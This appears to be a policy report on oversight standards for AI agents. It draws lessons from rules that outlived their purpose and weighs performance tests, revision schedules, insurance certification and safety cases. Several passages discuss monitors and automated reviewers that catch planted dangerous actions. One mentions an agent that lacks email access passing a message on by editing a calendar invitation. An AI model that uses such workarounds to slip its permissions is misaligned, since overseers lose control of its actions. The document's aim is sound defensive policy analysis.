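The July revision supports it in two ways. Each web request must now name the tool in a header, which is separate from the request's contents, so a gateway can block a tool without reading those contents. Servers must reject a request whose header and contents don't match, which stops an agent from labelling a deletion as a search. The revision also begins phasing out MCP's own logging feature and directs developers of remote servers to OpenTelemetry. Developers can switch without redesigning their tools because the boundary between a tool and its log was already clear.

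A gateway that reads only a message's envelope would still let the raw invoice rows reach the auditor. To block them, it has to inspect the message's contents and identify where the data came from.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, also argues that if standards such as MCP and A2A make connecting agents almost effortless, networks of agents could grow more complex faster than people can build safeguards for them. This is a forecast about a future economy of agents. The companies that Reid and colleagues spoke to in 2026 had barely begun to connect their agents.

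A boundary inside the system may also disappear as models improve. Today the invoice agent uses a subagent to read PDFs, and a rule could sensibly require a check whenever one agent hands work to another. A later model might read all 31 invoices and write the ledger corrections by itself. The vendor would then comply with the rule without checking anything, because there would be no handoff. If the rule instead required a separate subagent, vendors would have to keep a division of labour that no longer helped anyone.

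Boundaries between the system and the outside world should last much longer. However the vendor arranges its models, the agent still has to change the ledger to create a false debt and send a message to mislead the auditor. A check on those two actions would still work after a complete redesign of the system's internals.

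## Earlier rules that fixed a safeguard or a human's place

The rules for AI agents are too new for anyone to know how hard they will be to replace, but we can look at what happened to similar older rules. In 1937 American railroads agreed to keep a fireman on locomotives that had no fire to tend. From the 2000s, many organisations made people change their passwords every few months. A 1968 treaty requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and airliners must carry two pilots. The firemen and the password changes lasted for years after experts had found them unnecessary. Governments adapted the treaty fairly quickly, and the second pilot remains because nobody has shown that one pilot is as safe.

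### Firemen on engines without a fire

On a steam locomotive, the fireman tended the fire while the engineer drove. Diesel locomotives have no fire to tend, and in the 1920s some American railroads ran them in their yards without a fireman. The first serious dispute came in 1935, according to okthepk.ca's *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads*. The firemen's union threatened to strike against the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad, which agreed to put a fireman on its diesel passenger trains. In February 1937 most of the country's railroads signed the National Diesel Agreement, which required a fireman on nearly all diesels.

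Few of the railroads' negotiators had any experience with diesels. In 1937 the railroads had 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives, so about one engine in 200 was a diesel. These are the railroads' own figures, as reported by Emergency Board No. 208 (1985), one of several panels that US presidents appointed to help settle the dispute. Of the nine railroads that negotiated for the industry, six owned no diesels, and the other three mainly wanted to keep firemen off their electric commuter trains, which the agreement exempted. Agreeing to put firemen on 218 engines must have seemed a small concession. By about 1960 diesels had replaced steam, and the rule covered almost every freight train in the country.

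The railroads first made a concerted effort to drop firemen from freight and yard diesels in 1956, but the union refused and they withdrew the proposal. Canada moved faster. In January 1957 its government asked the Kellock Commission (1957) whether the Canadian Pacific Railway needed firemen on these engines. In December the commission reported that the railway did not need them, and the union later agreed to let Canadian trains run without them.

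In the United States, the railroads and the unions both asked for a commission, as President Kennedy noted in *Statement by the President Upon Receiving Report of the Presidential Railroad Commission* (1962). The commission held 96 days of hearings and concluded in February 1962 that thousands of firemen were not essential to safety or efficiency. The unions rejected its advice. In 1963, with a national strike about to begin, Congress forced the two sides into binding arbitration, which it had never done before.

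The arbitrators let the railroads eliminate 90% of firemen's jobs on freight and yard engines. Firemen with more than ten years of service kept a job for life, while many of the newest left with severance pay. The railroads cut 18,000 jobs and paid about $36 million in separation benefits. By 1970 they estimated that they had saved more than $1 billion (Emergency Board No. 177, 1970), though they had an interest in a high estimate.

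The railroads had so much to gain that they could have afforded to buy out the firemen much earlier. But American railway law made it easy for the union to refuse, because whichever side preferred an existing rule could keep it by waiting. In *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & Barberton Belt Railroad Company*, the appeals court judge Leventhal (1967) explained that work rules stay in force until the two sides complete a long legal procedure for changing them.

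Even the arbitration only partly ended the rule, because Congress had limited the award to two years. When it expired in 1966, the jobs already cut did not return, but the railroads could no longer use the award to cut more. According to a later ruling on Justia, any new train service again needed a fireman under the old diesel agreement. Some states also had "full-crew" laws that required firemen regardless of what the union agreed to.

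The firemen's union could hardly agree to eliminate firemen's jobs. In 1969 it merged with three others to form a union of more than 262,000 members. Emergency Board No. 177 credits this merger with making a compromise possible, because a single union could now combine the fireman's job with the brakeman's. The agreement of July 1972, preserved as SMART Union's *Mediation Agreement* (1972), treated firemen largely as engineers in training and didn't require them on any particular freight or yard train.

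About 5,000 firemen's jobs still existed in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen’s Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. That summer the other railway crafts accepted a deal that would have sent the question to arbitration. Each craft had a veto, and the firemen's committees rejected the deal by 46 votes to 43. Emergency Board No. 208 then recommended that railroads stop hiring firemen and wait for the existing ones to leave or retire, and the national agreement that followed took this approach. In 1986 engineers still earned an extra $4 a day for working alone on engines where the old diesel agreement would have required a fireman.

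The 1963 arbitrators found no evidence for the frequent charge that firemen did no useful work. Firemen watched the track, made small repairs and learned to drive. The arbitrators still allowed railroads to cut the jobs because a brakeman usually rode in the cab of a freight train already, so a second helper added little. The union later presented statistics linking a rise in accidents to the loss of firemen, but Emergency Board No. 177 was not convinced.

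Judging by this history, the jobs a rule creates could also cause lock-in for AI agents. Suppose a rule leads the hospital group to hire 40 people to approve its agents' actions. They will do some useful work, as the firemen did, and they will have a strong reason to defend the rule, even though anyone can learn to press "approve" in a minute.

### Passwords that expire

No union defended the password rules, and changing them cost very little. They lasted anyway.

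NIST, the US agency now working on standards for agents, published its guidance on electronic identity in 2004. The advice on passwords, which NIST manager Bill Burr had drafted in 2003, became the best-known source for the habits of changing passwords regularly and requiring a mixture of capitals, digits and symbols.

Both habits had a sensible rationale. If a website allows six wrong guesses a day, an attacker can make 2,190 guesses a year at the same password. Changing the password every 90 days cuts that to 540. The guidance measured a password's strength in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. It gave a typical eight-character password 18 bits and added 6 more if the website required mixed characters. That should make the password 2^6, or 64, times harder to guess.

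But people adapt to password rules in predictable ways. Many capitalise the first letter and put a digit at the end. An attacker who knows this and tries all ten digits needs only ten times as many guesses, not 64. When a password expires, many people make a small change, such as "Summer1" to "Summer2". In 2010 researchers at the University of North Carolina tested how predictable these changes were, using old passwords from more than 7,700 accounts. For about 41% of the accounts, someone who knew an earlier password and could test guesses offline could work out a later one within seconds.

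In June 2017, NIST reversed its advice, telling organisations that they should not require regular password changes but must still force a change after evidence of a break-in. NIST explains that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to change them soon, and that an attacker who has the old password can often guess the small change made to it. Burr told the *Wall Street Journal* that year that he regretted much of the original advice. Little data on real passwords existed in 2003, so the draft relied on a paper from the 1980s.

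The current edition of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues, 2025) turns the advice into a prohibition. Organisations that follow it "shall not" require periodic password changes or mixtures of character types. It relies more on length, with a minimum of 15 characters for a password that is an account's only protection. NIST released a draft of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024) in August, eleven months before the final version.

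NIST could correct only its own document. PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle card payments, still had a rule to change passwords every 90 days in the version published in March 2022, almost five years after NIST's reversal. By then the rule applied only where a password was the sole protection, and companies could continuously monitor their accounts instead. Microsoft dropped password expiry from its recommended Windows settings in 2019. Some websites still tell users to choose a new password every month or two.

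An administrator who ends password expiry may only have to change one setting and, unlike a typist trained on QWERTY, has nothing to relearn. Justifying the change is harder. An auditor's checklist may still include a question about how often passwords expire, and if somebody breaks in the month after the administrator drops the rule, people will ask why it was dropped. Nobody asks the administrator to explain a break-in that happened under the old rule because a user picked a predictable password like "Summer2". The users who lose a few minutes each time a password expires don't write the checklist.

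This strongly supports the view that auditors and precedent can keep a poor safeguard in use. It also suggests that a standards body can lose control of its own advice. Suppose a future European standard recommends approval before every outgoing email, and insurers, hospital purchasing departments and national authorities copy the recommendation into their own documents. The committee could withdraw it in 2030, and the bakery might still be approving emails in 2037.

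But password expiry was unusually easy to copy because the rule fits in one sentence, any auditor can check it, and it applies to every computer system. A requirement to approve each action has all three properties, while a requirement that oversight be "effective" has only the first.

### A driver in every vehicle

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic fixed a person's place much more directly. *Convention on Road Traffic* (Oman's Official Gazette, 2020) reproduces the consolidated text. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it at all times, and Article 13 requires the driver to keep it under control in all circumstances. The treaty's drafters had careless people in mind and didn't have to consider whether software could drive.

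Governments have adapted the treaty twice. An amendment that took effect in 2016 accepted driver-assistance systems that meet international technical rules or that the driver can override or switch off, but it still assumed that somebody was driving. In July 2020 eight countries, including France, Sweden and Russia, proposed a further change to give more legal certainty as automation increased, according to UNECE (2020), the UN body that hosts the talks.

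The result was Article 34bis (UNECE, *Amendments to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*, 2020). It keeps the requirement for a driver but treats it as met while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and national law on how people may use it. The exception applies only in countries that have such rules, so a government could accept the amendment without allowing driverless cars.

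It moved through the system fairly quickly:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | Eight governments propose the text |
| September 2020 | The UN working party on road safety adopts it |
| 14 January 2021 | The UN sends it to all the treaty's members |
| January 2022 | The members' acceptance becomes official |
| 14 July 2022 | The amendment takes effect |

*Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*, a record in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, confirms the last date. Two years is quick for a treaty with dozens of members, but it would be slow for a rule about AI agents, because their time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in that time if METR's trend continued.

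The procedure helps explain the speed. Governments have twelve months to object to a treaty amendment, and those that do nothing count as accepting it. The amendment takes effect unless enough members object. The United Nations' *Acceptance of Amendments to Articles 25 bis and 32* (2024) records a later change that passed this way because nobody had rejected it by the deadline. Under American railway law, by contrast, the old rule continued until the union agreed to a new one.

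The requirement for a driver may not have held anything back. The UK government (2021) thought the 1968 treaty was already flexible enough and called the amendment "merely clarificatory". It also noted that the Geneva Convention of 1949 contains the same requirement and that its members had not pressed for a change. The United States belongs to the 1949 convention, and in October 2020 Waymo opened a taxi service in Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. Germany, a member of the 1968 treaty, passed its own law on driverless vehicles in 2021, before Article 34bis took effect.

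So the wording was less of an obstacle than it appears. It may still have discouraged some investment, because a car maker planning a product for twenty countries would rather not depend on each of them interpreting the word "driver" generously. Nobody seems to have measured that effect. The eight governments evidently thought the uncertainty about the wording was worth removing.

Legislators could similarly amend the AI Act's requirement that "natural persons" oversee a high-risk system, keeping the sentence and adding that a tested automated reviewer satisfies it for certain actions. But the treaty amendment was easy partly because it left national governments to settle the difficult question of whether to allow driverless cars at all. Legislators can't leave such a question to national governments as easily in an EU law that applies directly in every member state.

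### Two pilots

The two-pilot rule requires airlines to keep an expensive second pilot, even though software flies the plane for most of a long journey. Unlike the fireman, though, the second pilot does work that nothing else can yet replace, as researchers found when they examined the role.

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. According to Travel Tomorrow, Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 for approval to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rested outside the cockpit. Both pilots would still be in the cockpit for takeoff and landing. With this change, airlines could use fewer pilots on long flights, which often carry a third or fourth so that pilots can take turns resting.

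EASA commissioned a study from the Dutch and German aerospace centres on whether one pilot could be as safe as two during cruise. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, combined published research, industry interviews and a large survey of pilots with two sets of experiments in realistic flight simulators. They concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that one pilot would be as safe.

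The first is illness. A second pilot notices when a colleague stops making sense, sweats or closes their eyes. In an earlier simulator study, noticing took 90 seconds on average, even when the signs were subtle. Existing sensors are less accurate than a second pilot, and pilots would probably refuse the more intrusive ones. Software could look for strange commands, but a pilot may not need to enter any for long stretches of the cruise, so a lack of commands could mean that everything is fine or that the pilot is unconscious.

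Pilots also check each other's decisions. In one experiment, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for an emergency diversion. Nobody corrected the mistake until the other pilot came back and they reviewed the decision together. Rutten and colleagues expect software to take over some predictable checks, but not all.

The resting pilot may also think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking, leaving the pilot in the cockpit to handle any emergency alone. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the resting pilot has about 15 to 30 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask. Toilet breaks are difficult too, because the planned solo periods last 120 to 150 minutes and healthy pilots go on average a little over two hours between breaks.

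The pilots in the cockpit struggled to stay alert too. In one experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and some pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Crews also found it hard to work together again after an interrupted rest. This is a warning for supervision by exception. An accountant who gets an alert after two hours on other work must also work out what has happened, though with much less at stake.

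Some of the study's experiments involved few pilots, and in those, sleepiness after waking didn't measurably affect the crews' performance. The manufacturers didn't share the details of the systems they are developing, so Rutten and colleagues could not judge how well these would work. They found that equal safety is unproven, not that a single pilot is dangerous.

EASA has postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025). The agency had already said in January 2025 that cockpits would have to change first (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research*, 2025).

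Like the firemen's rule, the two-pilot rule has defenders with an interest in keeping it. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, cites the study's conclusion in its case for two pilots, and ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* announces that other transport unions have joined the campaign. The manufacturers, on the other side, want to sell the new systems. Repeated independent reviews found that freight trains could run safely without a fireman, but the European researchers could not conclude the same about flying without a second pilot.

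For about 40 years, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) granted exemptions that let specially trained pilots fly certain Cessna Citation business jets alone, although the aircraft normally need two pilots. It ended these exemptions in September 2026. Godlewski (2026) reports in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* that the accident rate with one pilot was twice the rate with two. The FAA also found incomplete and falsified training records, and refused or withdrew the exemptions of 13 out of 14 training providers. Comoglio (2026) reports in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* that the decision affects about 1,250 aircraft.

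That doesn't prove that the missing pilot caused the extra accidents. Poor training may have caused some of them, and people who fly alone may differ from professional crews in other ways. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that two groups representing operators and pilots have asked the FAA to publish its data. Still, the episode shows how an alternative to a strict rule can fail. The FAA allowed a single pilot if that pilot had extra training, but the training fell short at nearly every provider. A standard that lets a company replace approvals with alerts could fail the same way if nobody checks the alerts.

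The number of people in an airliner's cockpit can change when the evidence is good enough, and it has changed before. Many airliners used to carry a flight engineer, who managed the engines and other systems. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that a new generation of jets could fly safely with two people in the cockpit, and the flight engineer's job gradually disappeared.

### What the four histories have in common

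| Rule | Delay | Who bore the cost of switching | Did copies outlast the original? | Was the rule wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firemen on diesels | 23 years, from the 1962 commission to 1985 | Firemen lost jobs, and railroads paid severance and kept long-serving staff | Some state laws still required firemen on passenger trains in 1985 | Largely. Firemen were useful but rarely necessary |
| Password changes and mixed characters | 7 years, from the 2010 study to NIST's reversal | Administrators and auditors, though the cost was small | Yes, in the card industry's standard and elsewhere | Yes, except after a break-in |
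| A driver in control | 2 years, from proposal to effect | Governments, which had to write national rules | The 1949 treaty still has the same requirement | It suited 1968, and may not have blocked much later |
| Two pilots | None shown | Manufacturers would pay for new cockpits, and some pilots would lose work | The original still stands | Not on current evidence |

The length of these delays depends on the start and end dates chosen. The firemen's delay of 23 years would be 10 if the count ended at the 1972 agreement, and 48 if it started with the 1937 diesel agreement.

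How quickly a rule changes seems to depend more on who has to agree than on the cost of switching. Ending password expiry was nearly free but took many years, because hundreds of organisations each had to correct their own rules. The firemen's union could refuse to agree to job cuts, but the railroads eliminated 18,000 jobs soon after Congress forced a decision. The treaty had one text, one procedure and a deadline for objections.

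European AI standards have some of the treaty's advantages, because the Commission can end a standard's legal benefit in every member state at once by withdrawing its citation. But any copies in contracts, insurance policies or national guidance would remain, as the 90-day password rule did.

These four cases can't show how often rules become locked in, because they were chosen for their lessons, not as a fair sample. Lists of famous examples will contain too many rules that were hard to change, because a dispute that lasts half a century produces commissions, court rulings and newspaper stories, while a rule that a committee quietly corrects after two years leaves almost no record. To measure the actual rate, someone would have to take every safety rule that one agency adopted in, say, 1990, decide which ones later evidence had made outdated, and count how long each of those stayed in force.

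## Writing oversight standards that can be revised

Governments could update the road treaty quickly because they had agreed in advance how to amend it. The people writing oversight standards for AI agents could also plan for change by requiring results instead of methods, setting dates for revision, or letting companies show that another design works equally well. These remedies make it easier to replace a bad design, but some also make it easier to drop a good one. The August 2026 switch from per-action approval to an automated reviewer is a useful test case for each remedy.

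### The case for a standard now

Some people can't protect themselves from a badly supervised agent. A job applicant, for example, doesn't choose the agent that ranks them and usually can't see how the employer oversees it. Mitchell and colleagues write that users now bear almost the entire burden of oversight, which developers and the companies that deploy agents should share. A minimum standard would shift some of that work to vendors, who can build a check once for all their customers.

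A minimum standard that required a person's approval only for irreversible actions might rarely interrupt agents, since only 0.8% of tool calls in Anthropic's February data seemed irreversible. About a fifth of the calls came from agents with no visible safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval. Both figures are rough because a model classified the calls and could not detect safeguards elsewhere in the customer's system.

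Buyers also need evidence they can compare. If one vendor's reviewer catches 89% of dangerous commands and another's catches 95%, the hospital group learns almost nothing unless both vendors ran the same test.

A standard can make liability clearer too. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that a widely used standard helps courts decide what reasonable care requires. Without one, a single ruling can change the legal position of every company that uses agents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* adds that companies are reluctant to build safeguards when they don't know what their regulator will accept.

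Finally, if no committee writes a standard, vendors' defaults will take its place, as Claude Code's approvals did. A committee might not choose better than the vendors, but it has to publish a draft and let outsiders comment.

### Anthropic's advice

In a February study, Anthropic says it is "too early to mandate specific interaction patterns", such as requiring a person to approve every action. Experienced users tend to move away from approving each action, so Anthropic expects such a rule to add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It recommends asking whether people are in a position to monitor agents and intervene effectively.

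In a March letter to NIST, Anthropic (2026) warned that overly prescriptive rules risk "locking in specific design patterns" before anyone knows which work best. It made the same argument about multi-agent systems, because companies are still trying many ways to build them.

Anthropic sells agents, and it acknowledges in the letter that much of their efficiency benefit disappears if a person has to approve every action. The letter also appeals to American competitiveness, which has no bearing on whether approvals catch mistakes. The February data comes from one company's customers, and many of the strongest findings concern programmers. It shows what experienced users do, but not that they are safer for it or that the safeguards they stop using don't work.

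In its letter, Anthropic still calls per-action approval an important backstop, asks NIST to develop shared definitions and tests, and accepts that regulators might sometimes build measurement into their rules. The request for shared tests deserves more weight than the rest of the advice because such tests could embarrass Anthropic as easily as its competitors. The August experiment later supported the company's doubts about approvals, although Anthropic ran it itself.

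A committee could follow this advice and still write a standard now, as long as the standard doesn't prescribe what the person does at each step.

### Measuring whether oversight works

Suppose a performance standard requires a company's oversight to catch more than 90% of dangerous actions. An independent tester could check this in four steps:

1. Write dangerous actions that fit the agent's real work, such as emailing raw invoice rows to the auditor.
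2. Mix them into ordinary work at a low rate, and make sure that none of them can actually run.
3. Record whether a person or an automated reviewer stops each one in time.
4. Count how many harmless actions they stop as well.

The tester needs a lot of planted actions. A reviewer who catches each one with probability *r* will catch all *n* of them with probability r^n. The table shows how often three reviewers of different ability would pass three versions of the test:

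| Test | Reviewer who catches 80% | Reviewer who catches 90% | Reviewer who catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch at least 11 of 12 | 27% pass | 66% pass | 88% pass |
| Catch all 29 | Under 1% pass | 5% pass | 23% pass |
| Catch at least 224 of 240 | Under 1% pass | 5% pass | 90% pass |

With 12 planted actions, a reviewer who misses one in five passes more than a quarter of the time. A test with 29 is strict enough, but it also fails most reviewers who deserve to pass. The tester needs about 240 to reliably distinguish a reviewer who catches 90% of planted actions from one who catches 95%.

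If one request in a hundred is a plant, 240 plants require 24,000 requests. A hospital that sends 200 emails a day would need 120 days, and by then the vendor may have changed the model. The bakery sends one email a month, so its test would take 20 years even if every email were a plant. A small company like the bakery would have to rely on the vendor's results, which can't show whether the company's owner reads the requests.

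Performance standards will tend to favour automated reviewers, partly because they are faster to test. Software can review 240 planted actions in an afternoon.

The choice of planted violations can decide whether a reviewer passes the test. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of the dangers visible in a single request but only 40% of cumulative violations, which depend on earlier steps. The reviewer scores 92% and passes if cumulative violations make up 5% of the test, but scores 67.5% and fails if they make up half. Nobody yet knows the right mix for most jobs.

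Some planted tests should also involve agents that stay within their permissions. Anthropic's letter describes an agent without email access that could pass on a message by editing a calendar invitation's description. A tester who plants only forbidden commands would not find out whether anyone notices this kind of workaround.

Companies will also try to improve their scores without improving their oversight. They could put their best reviewers on duty during the test or train the automated reviewer on leaked copies of the planted test actions. The simplest trick is to block nearly everything, so the tester also has to count how many harmless actions the system blocks. Anthropic's quick check alone would have exceeded a 90% requirement for blocking real overreaching actions, but it blocked enough harmless ones to make many users switch it off.

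*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares this kind of testing with checklists, which are cheaper but easier to pass without effective oversight. Experiments need specialists, and the results may not apply in other workplaces. The paper also discusses how often companies should repeat the experiments, since a software update or a new overseer could change the result. It suggests combining the two methods, using experiments where a checklist leaves doubt.

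Some errors are hard to test for because there is no agreed right answer. A tester can plant a false invoice, but planting an unfair rejection requires people to agree on what is fair, and the common definitions of fairness can't all hold at once. For the recruitment agent, the tester could use clear mistakes, such as rejecting an applicant for lacking a licence that is listed on their CV, but a good score on these would be weak evidence that subtler bias would be caught.

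A 90% requirement could have blocked the August switch, because the automated reviewer stopped only 89% of the planted commands. A regulator who applied the requirement only to new designs would have kept human approval, which stopped about 14%. If the rule instead required a new design to do at least as well as the old one, the switch would have passed, but so would a switch to a reviewer that stopped only 20%. A comparison with the old design therefore also needs a minimum score, which the regulator has to apply to both designs.

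### Several agents at once

Nobody has validated a way to measure oversight of several agents working together. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a standard would currently set requirements without the means to verify compliance. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on AI oversight is either conceptual or uses controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework from a 2025 research seminar, treats the evaluation of oversight as an open question.

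Even deciding what counts as a catch becomes difficult. Suppose the tester plants a misread invoice in a subagent's answer, and the main agent corrects it before any person sees it. Counting that as a catch could let a company pass without a working human overseer, but not counting it would give the company no credit for a check that worked.

An overseer's workload is also hard to predict from tests of one agent at a time. If each agent raises six alerts a day and each alert takes five minutes, one agent takes half an hour and sixteen fill an eight-hour day. The overseer will start missing alerts with far fewer agents than that, because some alerts arrive together. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that existing evidence doesn't establish the right threshold for intervention when people supervise many agents at once.

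This is a good reason not to put a number for multi-agent oversight into a standard yet, but it doesn't rule out simpler tests at the system's outer boundary. The tester could plant the misread invoice and check whether the false debt reaches the auditor, whatever happens between the agents. That would show whether the system as a whole works, but not whether the accountant contributed anything.

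### Wording that names the job

A standard could also describe what oversight has to achieve without setting a number or a method. For example, it could require that a person be able to detect and stop a serious error before it causes lasting harm. Approvals, alerts, or an automated reviewer that a person monitors could each satisfy that requirement. Such a standard would have allowed the August switch and could stay in force for years.

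*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that without concrete standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant". A company whose overseer missed an error can still argue that its design was the best available.

In practice, somebody usually fills in the details. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes this in UK data protection and financial services, where the law requires particular results. The regulator publishes guidance on how to achieve them, and its enforcement policy may be more lenient toward companies that followed the guidance. The duty to achieve a result then weakens into something closer to a duty of proper care. Flexible wording can therefore become a fixed checklist without any legislator voting for it, and auditors may keep using the checklist after the regulator changes its mind, as they did with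 password expiry.

Existing AI standards show the tradeoff between flexibility and useful detail. Trout and colleagues compared how four of them treat hallucinations, the false statements that models sometimes make. ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, doesn't mention hallucinations and only requires organisations to define and document how they verify their systems. AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, calls for specific safeguards, such as filters that check whether an answer has support in its sources, and requires outside testing. The ISO standard can last longer without revision because it contains so little detail about the technology.

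Regulators could make their guidance less likely to become a fixed requirement by always including at least two different designs that would comply. An auditor can easily turn a single example into a checklist, but would find it harder to insist on approvals if the guidance also listed alerts as acceptable.

### Revision dates and insurance

A detailed standard can stay useful if someone revises it often. AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that insures AI agents. It differs from the ISO standard in several ways:

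| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 2023 | 2025 |
| Revision | Probably every five years | Every quarter |
| Main subject | How an organisation manages AI | The security, safety and reliability of agents |
| Required test scores | None | Yes, with tests every quarter |

AIUC-1 is revised quarterly, so an outdated requirement could be removed within months. At METR's current rate, time horizons grow about 1.8-fold between revisions. Auto mode went from preview to default in about five months, which would have given a quarterly standard at least one chance to adapt. A standard revised every five years might still have required approvals in 2030.

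Trout and colleagues, who made the comparison between the standards, disclose that three of them, including the lead author, work for AIUC. They also acknowledge that AIUC-1 is burdensome and "something of a moving target" for companies.

Rune Kvist, a founder of AIUC, told Fortune (2025) that companies need one clear standard, and compared it to car crash tests, which independent bodies carry out. AIUC is less independent than that comparison suggests. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, while the vendor chooses the auditor who collects the rest of the evidence. A quarterly revision could weaken a requirement that customers dislike, and outsiders would have less time to object than during a European public enquiry. Frequent revision could therefore have let through a worse change as easily as the August one.

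Insurance gives AIUC a reason to resist that pressure, since an insurer loses money when a certified agent causes an expensive accident. But many harms never lead to a claim, such as when a rejected job applicant never learns that the agent misread their CV.

When insurers rely on a certificate, leaving the scheme becomes more expensive. Cyber insurers already offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. Suppose the recruitment vendor's insurance costs €40,000 a year before a 25% discount for holding an AIUC-1 certificate. If the vendor adopts a design that AIUC-1 doesn't accept, it loses €10,000 a year. In Arthur's model, the discount works like the legal bonus *p*. Trout and colleagues also explain that an insurer can refuse a claim because a certificate has lapsed, so even a vendor with a better design has reason to wait for the next revision.

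So AIUC-1, much like MCP, may become hard to leave even if its contents are easy to change. Established certifiers are already helping it spread. BSI, the British standards body, offers certification under the scheme through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

Private standards can also become law. In 1894 American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to deal with the fire risks of electrical equipment. At first no law required UL's approval, but building codes later required certified products. In 1996, for example, UL published a standard for devices that cut the power when wiring sparks dangerously. The US electrical code required these devices in 1999, and government engineers estimated that the devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires.

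That was a good safeguard to make compulsory, but Trout and colleagues warn that legislators could also lock in a premature standard. A law that cites the 2027 edition of AIUC-1 would not reflect the standard's later quarterly revisions, while a law that cites whichever edition is current would let a private company change the legal requirements every three months. They describe proposals for a compromise in which a government licenses private bodies to write standards and audit products, and can revoke those licences. Products that pass would get a legal presumption in their favour.

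Legislators could also give an oversight rule an expiry date. Those who want to keep the rule would then have to get it renewed, but whoever writes it has to decide what applies if it expires. When the railroads' award on firemen expired, for example, the old diesel agreement applied again to new trains. If a rule on approvals expired and no other rule applied, vendors who wanted weaker oversight would only have to delay its replacement. A safer arrangement would let the detailed requirement expire but keep a general duty to be able to stop serious errors.

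An expiry date would have allowed the August switch only if it happened to fall before August. A review could instead start when something measurable changes, such as when time horizons have grown fourfold. At the current rate, that growth takes about seven months.

A review also needs evidence. According to Nannini and colleagues, companies will learn where the European standards fail, but they probably won't have to tell the committee that writes them. The AI Act provides for sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision, and standards bodies can take part. Nannini and colleagues recommend that participants use a common format to report whether the standards themselves worked. Without these reports, a committee could find no complaints at its scheduled review and renew a rule that nobody follows properly.

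### As good as which human?

If a company wants to use a different design, somebody has to decide whether it is good enough. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by legal researchers at Queen Mary University of London, suggests that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Microsoft, which sells AI agents, funded the research.

The authors say that when a law requires reasonable care, a judge can imagine being in a person's position and ask what that person should have done, but can't do this for an AI system. Where performance can be measured well, as in reading medical scans, regulators could set a minimum score and raise it over time. For most other work, people in the same profession could assess the system's decisions as they would a colleague's. For example, an accountant can say whether a competent colleague would have opened the invoice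 before recording a debt of €16,560.

The result depends heavily on which human the company chooses for comparison. A reviewer that caught 10% of dangerous commands would do better than Anthropic's testers did late in a session (5%) but worse than they did early on (17%), and both of those rates are poor. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard, because it compares self-driving vehicles with "careful and competent human drivers". An oversight rule could similarly require comparison with a careful human reviewer who has time to read the evidence. Nobody tested the August reviewer against such a person, so it might not have passed.

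A slightly worse system may sometimes be acceptable. The paper's example is a diagnostic system that is a little less accurate than a specialist but much faster, in a field where specialists are scarce. In oversight, an automated reviewer that checks every action might do more good than an excellent accountant who has time to check only one in fifty.

Average performance also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Suppose 1,000 companies face the same new attack. If each has its own human reviewer, and each reviewer independently misses the attack 10% of the time, about 100 companies are harmed. If they all use the same automated reviewer, which misses one in ten kinds of attack, the attack harms either none of them or all 1,000. The average number harmed is the same, but a miss by the shared reviewer harms ten times as many companies at once. Trout and colleagues report that three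 model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so regulators should look at shared failures as well as average scores.

### Letting a company make its case

A standard could set a default design and let companies use another if they show that it works equally well. They could show this with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. European providers currently lose a legal benefit when they depart from a standard, so to remove the lock-in, an accepted safety case would have to bring the same benefit.

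Suppose the recruitment vendor wants to replace approval of each rejection with alerts. Its safety case might go like this:

1. **State the claim.** The alerts catch at least as many wrongful rejections as approvals do, and soon enough to help the applicant.
2. **Run both designs together.** For three months, managers keep approving rejections while the alerts run in the background. An outside tester plants clear mistakes and compares the results.
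3. **Set limits.** The claim covers warehouse and office jobs in two languages, with no more than 400 applications a day for each manager.
4. **Plan for failure.** If the alerts fall below an agreed score in a monthly test, the vendor returns to approvals.

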